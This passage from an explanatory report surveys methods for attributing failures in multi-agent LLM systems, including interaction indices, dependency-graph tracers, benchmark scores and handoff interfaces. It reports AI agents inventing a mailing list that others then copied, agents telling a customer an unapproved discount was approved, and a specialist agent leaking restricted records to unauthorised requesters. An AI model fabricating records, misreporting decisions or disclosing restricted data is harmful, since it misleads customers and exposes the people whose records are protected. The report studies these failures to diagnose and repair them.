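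Tang and colleagues replay the remaining actions as recorded but let the simulated environment respond to the changes. This would hide the loop in the ordering example, as the replayed messages did in the previous section. The purchasing agent's actions would receive all the blame, and the pair index for the two agents would be 0.

Leaving an agent out altogether raises other problems. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a group's effect can depend on the order in which its agents work and on how the system passes messages between them. In their puzzle experiments, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.706 in one order and 0.756 in the other. A value function assigns only one number to each group, so it cannot represent such differences. If a missing agent was supposed to supply an input, the investigator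 must also decide what the next agent receives instead.

### How the scale of harm affects the index

A threshold can create an interaction between agents that have no influence on each other. Suppose two agents in separate departments each waste 30 units a week, and the investigator defines harm as more than 50 units wasted in total. Neither agent causes harm alone, but together they do, so the pair index is 1, the same as in the ordering example. If harm is instead measured in units wasted, the index is 60 − 30 − 30 = 0, because the waste adds up.

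The ordering example passes this check. Over ten weeks, the two agents together cause the shop to discard about 750 units. The purchasing agent's margin alone causes 100 units of waste, and the forecasting agent's rule alone causes none. The pair index is therefore about 650 units, so nearly 90% of the waste occurs only when the two are combined. The Shapley values are no longer equal, because the purchasing agent wastes some stock by itself. They are about 325 units for the forecasting agent and 425 for the purchasing agent. An investigator should calculate the index on a graded scale wherever one exists, and be suspicious of an interaction that appears only with a threshold.

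Some harms, such as the overdraft, have a real threshold. In the overdraft, the agents interact through the limit on a shared resource, even if none of them changes its behaviour in response to another. An investigator cannot tell from the index alone whether a threshold is real or comes from the investigator's own definition.

### Noise and the number of runs

An exact calculation requires the outcome for every possible group of agents. Five agents can form 32 groups, ten can form 1,024, and twenty can form more than a million. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so each group needs many runs. At 50 runs per group, the number Sun and colleagues used for each of their puzzles and arrangements, ten agents would require 51,200 runs.

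Pair indices are particularly sensitive to noise because each second difference combines four measured outcomes. If the errors are independent and of equal size, the error in the difference is twice that of a single outcome, so reaching the same precision takes four times as many runs. In Liu's data, for example, the second difference for reasoning and reflection, with tools present, was 0.126 in the first set of runs but 0.045 when averaged over ten sets. The three-way dividend for tools, reasoning and reflection was 0.175, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.352.

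The interactions may also disappear when developers change the model. Over ten sets of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, an agent with tools alone scored 0.233 and one with all five components scored 0.177. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding scores were 0.396 and 0.398. An index calculated before an upgrade may therefore not apply afterwards.

An investigator can save runs by testing each pair only with the rest of the team active. For ten agents, this requires 56 groups instead of 1,024: the full team, ten teams with one agent at baseline and 45 with two. But for the shared account, every pair's second difference in the full team is −1, so the investigator would see three redundant pairs and miss that any two agents are enough to cause the harm.

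Random sampling keeps the different contexts. Tang and colleagues tested it on simulations with four agents and five time steps, which give 20 actions and over a million possible groups of actions. With 1,000 samples, the estimated Shapley values usually had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones, where 1 means that the two sets of values are proportional. With ten samples, the average similarity fell as low as 0.66 for one model. These results are for individual shares, and Heidari and Rabusseau warn that sampling errors grow sharply for interactions between several players.

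One method fits a simplified model to the outcomes of a small number of groups and calculates both Shapley values and pair indices from that model. On graphs of molecules, about 50 evaluations were enough to bring the Shapley values above 0.99 similarity. The method assumes that most interactions follow the links of a known graph, so it could suit agents that communicate only by message. But if two agents interact through a shared file that the graph leaves out, the simplified model may underestimate their interaction.

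Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by having a language model read one trace and judge which earlier statements each later statement relied on. From these judgments, the method works out which sets of agents were sufficient to produce each part of the answer. On 50 medical questions with three agents, it needed 13.7 model calls per question, against 95.9 for testing every group, and its rankings of the agents agreed fairly well with the exact ones (rank correlation 0.814). The agents in this test worked on separate parts of each question and did not interact, so the result does not show that the method can measure interactions.

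Jiang and colleagues' approach handles redundancy better than removing one agent at a time. If two agents supply equivalent information, removing either changes little, so both appear unimportant. Their approach can represent the two as alternatives. It also calculates how much of the result depends jointly on a set of agents, but then divides that amount equally among the set's members, which discards the information about the pair. Someone investigating an interaction failure would want the joint amounts before the division.

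For very large populations, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann–Shapley value, a continuous version of the Shapley value. The method raises every agent's activity together from a baseline to its actual level and adds up how strongly the overall outcome responds to each agent along the way. The researchers applied it to 1,671,587 Bluesky users. On one topic, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the total attribution. The same method gave that group 48% in samples of 100 users drawn from the most visible accounts, so a small, convenient sample can give the wrong answer about the whole population.

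The calculation is fast because it uses a formula for the outcome, such as the logarithm of the product of average reach, activity and replies. It does not rerun the system, so it cannot show how the other users would have behaved if one had acted differently. The researchers do not present a large share as evidence that a user caused the outcome in that sense. The method also assigns shares to individuals rather than pairs, and 1.67 million users would form about 1.4 trillion pairs.

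### From a pair to a fault

Even an exact, noise-free index shows only which agents to examine together, not what is wrong with their connection. If each agent's baseline in the flight booking from the first section is to deal properly with the missing details, switching either agent alone to its baseline would prevent the wrong ticket. The value function is then the same as in the ordering example, and both pairs have an index of 1. But the booking failed because of an incomplete message and the settings that filled the gap, while the ordering failed because a shared record contained orders where the forecasting agent expected sales. The indices are the same because they are calculated from outcomes, which do not depend on how the influence travelled.

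Measuring the pairs in the puzzle experiments did not explain why two identical models did worse together than a single agent with the whole puzzle, so Sun and colleagues had to examine the conversations. They looked for four problems: an agent stated facts that neither half of the puzzle contained, did not ask its partner for missing facts, did not combine the two halves before answering, or accepted an answer without working it out again. Of the failed runs, 67% had at least two of these problems.

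Adding four instructions, one against each problem, recovered an estimated 38% of the lost performance, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The instruction that mattered most varied with the type of puzzle. On spatial puzzles such as mazes, all four together recovered 27% of the loss, but only 2% without the instruction to rework the answer. On puzzles about relationships between items, leaving out the instruction to state only known facts reduced the recovery from 41% to about zero, although the margins of error were much wider. A developer could not have chosen between these instructions based only on how much performance each pair had lost.

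## Tracing errors through the graph of messages

An interaction index can show that two agents caused a harm together, but not how one affected the other. A dependency graph can help with that, because its arrows show which steps, messages or errors fed into which later ones. An investigator follows the arrows backwards from the failure and ignores every step that has no path to it.

### From a trace to a graph

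*GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the order of events is a poor guide to where an error began. An agent retrieves outdated data at step 2. Other agents use the data at steps 6, 9 and 13, each correctly given what it received. At step 18, an agent that combines the findings discovers that they contradict newer information. Someone reading the log would first notice trouble at step 18, but following the graph's arrows back from there leads to step 2.

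To build such a graph, the investigator first decides what each node represents. The simplest choice is one node per step. GraphTracer creates a node only for information that a later step reuses, which leaves about half as many nodes as steps. Other tools add nodes for whole phases of the task or for stored memories.

Drawing the arrows is harder because, as *AgentTrails* (2026) points out, raw traces rarely record dependencies. *AgentTrace* (2026) draws an arrow from each action to the same agent's next action, from sending a message to receiving it, and from an action that produces data to one that uses it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, rejects arrows based on time order alone, because one step can follow another without depending on it.

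The evidence for an arrow can come from three places, and the survey warns that they are not equally reliable:

| Source of the arrow | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software log | The system records that a step read a particular file or message | Developers must set up the logging before the run |
| The agent's own statement | The agent cites the earlier outputs it used | It may cite something it did not use, or use something it does not cite |
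| A language model's guess | A model reads the finished trace and infers the links | It may invent links or miss them |

GraphTracer gives each output an identifier and prompts the agents to cite the ones they use. Most other attribution methods work from finished logs, so they have a model guess which outputs each agent used. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) weights the graph's arrows by the model's attention (an internal measure of how strongly it draws on each earlier part of a text) instead of asking the model.

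The search then begins at the failure and collects every node with a path to it. This usually leaves several candidates. To choose among them, GraphTracer prioritizes nodes that feed many others or lie on many paths to the failure, then estimates whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

### Four methods compared

GraphTracer and three methods from 2026 all follow this general plan:

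| Method | Input | Graph | Search | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTracer (October 2025) | Trace, with citations if available | Reused pieces of information | Back from the final output | One node and a path from it to the failure |
| CHIEF (February 2026) | Finished log | Phases, agents and steps | Back through the phases, then down to agents and steps | One agent and one step |
| DCFA (September 2026) | Finished log and the correct answer | Steps, linked around suspected mistakes | Both ways from a first guess | One step |
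| EMFA (October 2026) | Task and finished log | Steps and phases, plus a separate graph of loops | Back from the failure, then forward | One agent and one step |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* introduces CHIEF, a method that searches for the source of a failure without rerunning the system. A language model divides the run into phases, using worked solutions to similar tasks as a guide, and writes down what each phase should have achieved. CHIEF then looks for phases that fell short, then for agents within those phases, then for steps. For each suspect step, the model checks whether the inputs were already wrong. It also drops errors that a later step corrected.

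*DCFA* has the strictest rule for drawing arrows. It draws an arrow from one step to another only if a language model judges that the first step came earlier, that the second would not have happened without it, and that the first was enough to cause the second. This filters out coincidences, but, applied literally, it also filters out joint causes, which are what an investigator of an interaction failure is looking for. The graph gets no arrow if two steps cause a third only in combination, because neither is enough by itself, or if either would have caused it alone, because neither was necessary.

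Once DCFA has a first guess, it moves along the graph's arrows in both directions. A model estimates how much closer the final answer would get to the correct one as more of the run is corrected, and DCFA follows the steps that bring the largest improvement.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA. The method traces back from the failure to collect steps, then goes through them in time order and labels where an error appeared, changed or was corrected. It also searches for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. Each search supplies up to two candidates, and a model picks one by judging which repair would have prevented the failure.

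Most of these methods build a graph of how the agents affected one another, use it to find a single step, and leave the connections out of the result. In one *DCFA* case, three agents had to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the orchestrator passed them on without checking at step 9. At step 12, an assistant made up a solution and answered "k" instead of a backtick. *DCFA* acknowledges that the earlier errors contributed, but its method returns only step 12, because correcting that step would help most. That result would not show a developer that the orchestrator forwards incomplete findings.

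GraphTracer is a partial exception because it returns a path as well as a starting point, but the path is often wrong. On its own test set, without access to the correct answer, its path accuracy was 13% for programming tasks, 41% for mathematics and 26% for general agent tasks. A newer method, *DeFA* (2026), identifies the type of failure as well as the agent and step, but it does not identify a connection.

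The discarded arrows often contain the key evidence of an interaction failure. EMFA's arrows record what information passed from one step to the next. In the flight booking example from the first section, an arrow would show that the request reached the booking agent without a departure airport. Reporting only the chatbot or only the booking agent omits this evidence.

### Scores on Who&When

The table gives accuracy on the Who&When dataset, first for the agent and then for the step:

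| Method | Language model | Correct answer supplied | Magentic-One logs | Automatically built systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTracer | Its own 8-billion-parameter model | No | 69.7%, 28.0% | 67.4%, 44.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 72.4%, 29.3% | 68.8%, 45.6% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 74.1%, 32.8% | 66.7%, 50.0% |
| GraphTracer | Its own 8-billion-parameter model | Yes | 74.9%, 28.6% | 76.6%, 50.0% |
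| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 77.6%, 29.3% | 76.8%, 52.0% |
| DCFA | GPT-5 | Yes | Step only: 24.1% | Step only: 47.6% |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1-671B | Yes | Step only: 22.4% | Step only: 53.2% |

The rows without the correct answer are closer to real use, because a developer whose system has failed often doesn't know what it should have produced.

Small differences between the methods' scores mean little. There are only 58 Magentic-One logs, so EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points over CHIEF in step accuracy amounts to two logs. The methods also ran on different language models. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer models, EMFA's step accuracy fell to 25–29% on the Magentic-One logs and about 40% on the others, which suggests that its prompts suit GPT-4o especially well. GraphTracer's scores may not cover the same failures, since its paper reports 127 test cases and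 Who&When contains 184 logs.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the graph. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* tested CHIEF's parts separately, with the correct answer supplied. On the Magentic-One logs, a model that read the whole log found the right step 5.2% of the time and the right agent 50.0% of the time. Giving it the graph raised step accuracy to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy to 37.9%. Adding the guided search raised these to 22.4% and 51.7%, and the full method, which adds the final checks, reached 29.3% and 77.6%. The graph alone therefore helped the model locate the step, but agent accuracy improved on the whole-log result only when the guided search was added.

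Graphs also aren't the best way to find the faulty step in every setting. FAMAS, which reruns a system many times and compares the runs statistically, reached 41.4% on the Magentic-One logs with the correct answer supplied. It used six to eight times as many tokens as CHIEF, so the graph's main advantage there is lower token use. None of these scores measures how well a method identifies interaction failures, because Who&When's labels always name one agent and one step.

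### EDGE and the links between kinds of error

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to find many errors in a trace instead of one. The graph describes a whole collection of traces. Each node is a kind of error, and an arrow from A to B means errors of kind A tend to lead to errors of kind B.

One graph comes from TRAIL, whose annotators marked the type and position of each error. Another comes from MAST, a dataset that sorts failures of multi-agent systems into categories. MAST's labels do not include positions, so a language model added them.

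The first screening follows the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who proposed in 1970 that a cause comes before its effect and makes it more likely. For each pair of error types, EDGE calculates

Prec(A, B) = the share of traces containing both in which A came first

Δ(A, B) = P(B | A) − P(B | no A)

and keeps the pair if both numbers are high enough. The arrow's weight is the square root of their product. Suppose, for example, that A comes first in 80% of the traces with both errors, and that B occurs in 60% of traces with A but only 30% of traces without it. The weight is then √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.49. A second screening removes arrows that add little, such as indirect ones, by looking for the acyclic graph that best predicts the errors with few arrows.

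These screenings detect patterns but can't show that A causes B, so Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on each remaining arrow. They took traces in which A came before B, had a language model rewrite the faulty step to remove A, and let the run continue with every tool result fixed at its original value. One model then checked that A was gone, and another checked whether B was still there. They considered the arrow validated if B disappeared often enough.

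This is better evidence than time order and probability, but it has two weaknesses. Every trace in the test originally contained B, and the formula makes no comparison with reruns that leave A in place, so B might disappear only because the model wrote something different the second time. This is realistic, since agents in the tests by Canale and Soulis sometimes succeeded just by trying again. Fixing the tool results also hides any effect that passes through a tool. In the ordering example, it would freeze the forecasting agent's reading of the order record, breaking the loop.

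To detect errors, EDGE combines the validated arrows with unvalidated ones that have a high weight. A language model reads a trace along with the graph and lists the errors it finds. EDGE then looks up which other errors tend to follow the listed ones, and the model checks the trace again for them.

The table shows results for some of the models. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the model misses errors or reports false ones:

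| Model | TRAIL, assistant tasks | TRAIL, software tasks | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 33.5 → 42.1 | 26.7 → 39.0 | 35.0 → 41.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 25.8 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 30.1 | 17.8 → 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7 → 28.3 | 16.7 → 26.5 | 22.9 → 30.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 37.1 → 30.3 | 8.7 → 21.9 | 24.4 → 40.3 |
| Qwen models | 12.4 → 26.6 | 2.1 → 10.3 | 16.1 → 15.6 |

In the main comparison, F1 rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Gemini-2.5-Flash on assistant tasks and the Qwen model on MAST. Scores also rose in all six tests with GPT-5 and a newer Qwen model. A graph with randomly chosen arrows did worse than the real one for four of five models, so the choice of arrows seems to matter.

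EDGE was much less useful for finding where an error happened. On TRAIL's software tasks, no model got both the type and the position of an error right more than about 2% of the time, and five of the eight models never got both right. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the graph, which they built from the kinds of error that occur together.

On MAST, accuracy fell for seven of eight models even though they found more of the real errors, because the additional false alarms outnumbered the additional correct detections. A program that always answered "no error" would have been right 69.5% of the time, more often than any model with or without EDGE. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since such a program would be useless, but a developer using EDGE should still expect to check many false alarms.

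The graphs in the main tests were built partly from the same traces that the models diagnosed. When Hou and colleagues tested two models on traces kept out of the graph, F1 still rose for both. On TRAIL, the gains were 8.4 points for Mistral-Small-3.1 and 2.4 for GPT-oss-120B, and on MAST they were 1.9 and 12.4. These gains suggest that error patterns carry over to new traces, although the TRAIL test had only 25 traces and each result comes from a single run.

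EDGE's arrows connect kinds of error, not agents. One validated arrow in TRAIL runs from formatting errors to failures in handling context. A developer might reasonably fix the formatting errors first, but the arrow does not show whether different agents made the two kinds of error, which agents they were, or whether any message passed between them. The ordering example has no errors of this sort, so EDGE's graph would be empty.

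### The list that never existed

A graph of messages also misses influence that travels through shared files, such as the AI Village's contact list mentioned in the first section. According to the organisers' account, AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, four agents were trying to gather 100 people in person to celebrate a story the agents had written. OpenAI's o3 told Claude Sonnet to look up the invented list of 93 people. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and named the empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

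All four agents then tried to recover the list. Claude Opus "rebuilt" it from its mailbox, producing a list of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version added three venues it had contacted, and o3's eventually included some media outlets. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser suggested that one agent had hallucinated the data "and then you all recorded it to your memory". The event went ahead in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

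The episode started with o3's request to Sonnet, which a message graph would include, and the agents also shared a group chat. Reid and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the belief then spread from agent to agent through the file system "with no message ever being sent". The available accounts do not show how much each channel contributed. But if an agent came to believe in the list because it found the file, a message graph would have no arrow leading to that agent's search. GraphTracer treats nodes without incoming arrows as natural candidates for the root cause, so it might flag an agent that had been misled.

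Memory creates a similar gap. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in the AI Village repeatedly summarise what they know. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as given.

Developers can close these gaps by making files and memories part of the graph. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives each memory record a node and logs an arrow when an agent creates, uses or updates the record. *MAP-Graph* (2026) attaches a list of sources to each entry in a shared memory, and a summary inherits the sources of the entries it condenses. If sources had been tracked this way, the other agents could have seen that Sonnet's file was based on a request from o3 and not on any document.

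Logging has to be in place before the failure, and it must not record too much. MAP-Graph links a new entry to every source the agent could see, including ones it may have ignored. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* warns that a missing arrow can let a contaminated memory go undetected, while a false one leads the repair tool to discard good memories.

### Loops

The ordering example shows another limit. If the trace contains only messages, the graph has one arrow per week, from the forecast to the order, and nothing connects the weeks. Each forecast appears to have no cause. If the developers also log the shop's order record, the weeks form a chain:

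record 100 → forecast 100 → order 110 → record 110 → forecast 110 → order 121 → record 121 → …

This is the loop unrolled over time, with new nodes for each week. GraphTracer and AgentTrace both require an acyclic graph, in which no path returns to its starting point, so they can represent the loop only in this form. The requirement is reasonable for individual events, since a later event cannot influence an earlier one. But a search back from the 161 units ordered in week 5 would pass through every earlier forecast and order and end at the accurate figure of 100 without finding an error. The chain also would not show that the same two agents kept repeating the same exchange.

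An investigator can recover the loop by merging all nodes for the same activity, so that the forecast leads to the order, the order to the record, and the record back to the forecast. *AgentTrails* merges repeated activities this way and counts how often each occurred. The merged graph shows the loop, but not whether orders grow, shrink or stay level with each pass. That depends on the size of each step's effect, which is covered in the section on stability.

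Some attribution methods search for loops, which can help. Removing EMFA's loop search lowered its step accuracy on the automatically built systems from 50.0% to 33.3%. However, EMFA searches for agents that repeat an attempt without making progress, and the ordering agents complete their task every week. Even when EMFA finds a loop, it reports only the earliest step that started or sustained the repetition. CHIEF attributes the failure to the planning agent if it keeps giving the same command despite error messages, and to the agent carrying out the plan if that agent keeps failing after the planner changes approach, but no error messages appear in the ordering example.

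### Influence and fault

Even a complete graph shows only influence, and an agent can influence a failure without being at fault. In one Magentic-One run discussed in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, the result had to be within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted this limit at step 14, the web-browsing agent disregarded it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. The arrow from step 14 to step 16 would look the same whether the orchestrator had passed on the limit badly or the browsing agent had ignored a clear instruction.

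The methods settle such cases with additional rules about responsibility. CHIEF assigns blame to a step that receives valid inputs and produces a wrong result. EMFA has principles for dividing responsibility between the author of a plan and the agent that carries it out. These rules serve the same purpose as the registered duties in Audita. Two investigators who agree on every arrow in the graph could still blame different agents if they apply different rules.

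CHIEF's rule gives no clear answer in the ordering example. The figure of 110 in the shop's record is the correct order amount, but the forecasting agent mistakes it for sales. That agent copies the figure accurately, and the purchasing agent adds 10% as instructed. To find the fault, an investigator has to compare what the record contains with how the forecasting agent interprets it. An arrow between the record and the agent shows only that the agent read the record.

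## Message formats and handoff rules as the faulty part

In the ordering example, the shop's record has a single field, "orders", which the purchasing agent fills with purchases and the forecasting agent reads as demand. The fault is therefore in the interface, the set of formats and rules through which components exchange information. An investigator can test this by changing only the interface and rerunning the system.

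### What protocols settle and what they leave open

A protocol is an interface that many developers agree to share. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 protocols for AI agents and divides their work into three layers. The communication layer delivers a message, the syntactic layer fixes its format, and the semantic layer makes sure both sides understand it the same way. If a user asks for a flight to Springfield, the first two layers can work perfectly without anyone finding out whether the user means Illinois or Massachusetts. Agents also need rules about who may ask whom for what.

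The two most widely used protocols have different purposes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, Google released A2A in April 2025, its developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and in August it joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation. The table shows what each protocol settles:

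| Level | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Self-contained requests, with an optional extension for long jobs | Tasks with defined states, which the caller can follow |
| Format | A schema for each tool's inputs and outputs | Messages made of text, files, links or structured data |
| Meaning | Left to developers | Left to developers |
| Permission | Rules for authorising an application to use a server | Rules for authenticating the caller, but no identity for the person behind the request |

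A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a message may contain. It can require "orders" to be a whole number, but this does not establish whether the number counts units sold or units bought. A2A makes misunderstandings harder to spot because the caller can see what the other agent offers and how far the task has got, but not that agent's tools, memory or plan.

Agents now have some built-in ways to clarify what a message means. An A2A task can pause in a state called "input required", and the announcement by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes how a tool can return a question in the middle of a call. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that agents lack such features, so developers have to handle clarification in prompts and custom code, is therefore now too strong. However, the receiver has to notice that something is unclear before it can use either feature.

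Message formats can also omit information needed for permissions. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the data company Eon explain that they put three agents behind A2A and found that it did not carry the identity of the person asking. They would choose A2A again, although it also carried too little information about sources for a second person to check an answer.

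For *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same system with each protocol. With MCP, they had to write their own code to track conversations and tasks. A2A handled both but was considerably more complex to implement. In both versions, they used a separate agent to check whether the result matched the user's request, because correct formatting does not guarantee a match.

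### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs used different units for the same number. Software at Lockheed Martin calculated the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but navigation software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory read the results as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. They had planned for the orbiter to pass about 226 km above Mars, but it came within about 57 km, too low to survive.

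Both programs did their own calculations correctly, and the file passed between them was readable. But this was not an interaction failure in the strict sense, because Lockheed Martin's software breached a written interface specification that required newton-seconds. In the Mars Polar Lander, by contrast, every component met its requirements.

The orbiter case shows that documenting what a value means is not enough. A document specified the units, but the file contained only numbers, and nothing in the exchange checked them against the specification. If each number had carried its unit, the navigation software could have converted or rejected it.

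### How a handoff can be at fault

Handoffs between agents can go wrong in at least six ways:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing field | A flight request reaches the booking agent without a departure airport |
| One word with two meanings | "Orders" stands for both demand and purchases |
| Lost uncertainty | A manager leans towards a discount, and the next document records it as approved |
| Lost constraint | A request for staff records arrives without the limits on what the requester may see |
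| No acknowledgement | The sender assumes that the receiver has read a message that is still waiting |
| No timeout | An agent waits indefinitely for an answer |

Faults in format often produce an error message. For example, a program written for an older version of A2A receives a specific error if it contacts an agent that supports only version 1.0. Faults in meaning usually produce a plausible result instead. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives the example of a program that had to find 600 kilowatts of capacity in two data centres. One had 400 kilowatts available, and the other's record was missing. The program replaced the missing value with zero, a common shortcut, so it reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that might not have existed.

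Timeouts can cause trouble even when a protocol defines task states. By default, a call in A2A returns only when the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this reasonable for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job. A sender that receives no acknowledgement may repeat its request, and a purchasing agent that receives the same request twice may buy twice.

### Changing the interface while the agents stay the same

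An interface-swap test keeps the agents' models, instructions, tools and task fixed, changes one feature of the interface, and reruns the system. If H(A, I) is the share of runs that end in harm with agents A and interface I, the effect of changing the interface to I′ is

E = H(A, I) − H(A, I′)

The investigator should measure both terms with new runs, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by chance. The test should also record whether the system still completes its task, since an interface that blocks every message would prevent most harms.

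In the ordering example, a developer can split "orders" into two fields, "units sold" and "units purchased". The record's software fills the first from the till and stores the purchasing agent's entries in the second. When the forecasting agent requests last week's figure, it receives the units sold. Both agents follow the same rules as before, but orders stay at 110 a week and the harm disappears, so E = 1 − 0 = 1. Renaming the field without changing its contents would have no effect in this example, although agents built on language models might respond to a clearer name.

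Changing the interface or switching either agent to its baseline is enough to prevent the harm, so the test does not identify the interface as the only place for a repair. The test also cannot show whether anybody broke a rule, so an investigator needs the specifications too. If NASA had inserted a program that multiplied Lockheed Martin's figures by 4.45, the orbiter would have been safe with both original programs unchanged, even though one of them had breached its specification.

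With language models, it can also be hard to separate an agent from its interface. An instruction such as "always state your units" is part of the agent's prompt, but it changes the format of its messages. The investigator has to decide beforehand what counts as the interface and report that choice with the result.

### A lost field name

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) audit one kind of handoff in detail in *AppSci-Bench*, which tests how well language models build agents for businesses. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated client, then delegated the programming through two free-text fields to a coding agent that did not see the rest of the conversation. The orchestrator knew that the client's files would arrive in a field called "file_data". Its instructions told it to include relevant context when delegating, but not to copy such names exactly.

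One study examined 292 programs built with seven models. It counted a handoff loss if the orchestrator had the field name needed to read attached files, none of its messages to the coding agent included that name, and the finished program never used it. This happened in 29 programs, or 23% of the 126 that had to read attached files. In one case, the coding agent guessed three other names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

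One task, finding policy violations in documents, accounted for 24 of the 29 handoff losses. Its description had no separate section on the interface. On that task, programs with a handoff loss averaged 0.18 and the others averaged 0.44. The loss probably does not explain the whole gap, because the weaker models lost the name more often and may also have written worse programs.

| Model | Programs that lost the field name, out of 18 |
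|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also built the same programs in their developers' own coding tools. In those tools, the agent that wrote the code could read the interface file itself, and all 54 programs read their attachments. This resembles an interface-swap test, but the coding tools differed in other ways too, and Claude Code used more computation on average. The researchers plan to give their coding agent the specification as a file, and comparing that version with the current one would be a proper test.

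The audit probably underestimates how much information the handoffs lost. It checked only for exact field names, because a program either contains them or doesn't. The orchestrator may also have left out business rules or the client's answers, which are much harder to trace.

### Lost certainty and lost permissions

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied what agents lose when they pass on ordinary office information. They simulated five workflows and ran each with ten language models. In one workflow, agents used a meeting transcript to write a summary, a customer record, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. In one example, a finance manager personally favoured an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out the lack of approval, and the customer received an email presenting the discount as approved.

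Across 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the discount had approval, or whether anyone had submitted it for approval, in 38 (25.3%). The table gives the share of documents that misstated each kind of information the first time the agents produced them:

| Information | Summary | Customer record | Forecast | Draft email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How certain it was | 93.8% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 37.0% |
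| Whether there was a decision | 2.1% | 28.7% | 25.3% | 22.0% |
| Which issues remained open | 18.5% | 31.3% | 18.0% | 34.7% |

Nearly every summary misstated how certain the information was, but almost all reported the decision correctly. Errors about the decision became common one step later, most often starting in the customer record's status field. A tool that looks for the first false statement about the discount would therefore often select the customer record, even though the summary already lacked the information needed to fill it in correctly.

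In another workflow, which tested permissions, an agent passed a request for information to a specialist that had access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs (77.8%), restricted information reached someone who was not entitled to it. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did.

Ma and colleagues then repaired the workflows and reran each one 20 times with the same models and task. When the delegation included the requester's verified permissions, no restricted information reached an unauthorised person, and the specialist still answered the request every time. The reruns used only one model, and the original disclosure rates varied widely between models. The model with the lowest rate had disclosed restricted information in one of nine runs, so it would have had roughly a 10% chance of 20 clean runs without the repair. For the other nine models,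 20 clean runs without the repair would be extremely unlikely.

The discount workflow was harder to repair. The email was still wrong in 3 of 20 runs, a sample too small to show whether the error rate had really fallen from 25.3%. Software can attach and enforce a permission because it is a definite list, but an agent has to judge for itself how certain a manager sounded. An audit of all 100 repaired runs across the five workflows also found 30 problems that the repairs had not targeted. Some repairs added checks to the workflow, so these experiments tested more than message formats.

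There is little direct evidence on whether structured handoffs work better than free text. The closest experiment by Ma and colleagues concerns audit reports. One model examined 100 runs twice, first with a required report format and then with a simple free-text prompt. It flagged 44 of 44 planted failures with the format and 43 without it, so the format hardly affected detection. A weaker model, Grok 4.20 Reasoning, flagged only 18 of the 44 even with the format. The first model's citations pointed to identifiable steps in 80 of 81 structured findings but only 42 of 87 free-text ones. If handoffs behave similarly, structure would mainly make an agent's statements easier to check.

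### Writing an interaction contract

Song proposes an interaction contract for every point where responsibility, evidence or permissions pass from one agent to another. The idea comes from design by contract, a method in software engineering that states what a component requires and what it guarantees. The table lists the main fields, with illustrative entries for the message from the forecasting agent to the purchasing agent:

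| Field | What it contains | Ordering example |
|---|---|---|
| Input obligations | The context that the handoff must include | Last week's sales and next week's forecast |
| Known facts | What the sender has verified | The till recorded 100 units sold |
| Hypotheses | What the sender believes but has not verified | The shop will sell 100 units next week |
| Limitations | Known gaps in the evidence | The till was offline on Tuesday morning |
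| Allowed actions | What the receiver may do | Order this product from the usual supplier |
| Decision owner | Who has authority to make the change | The purchasing agent |
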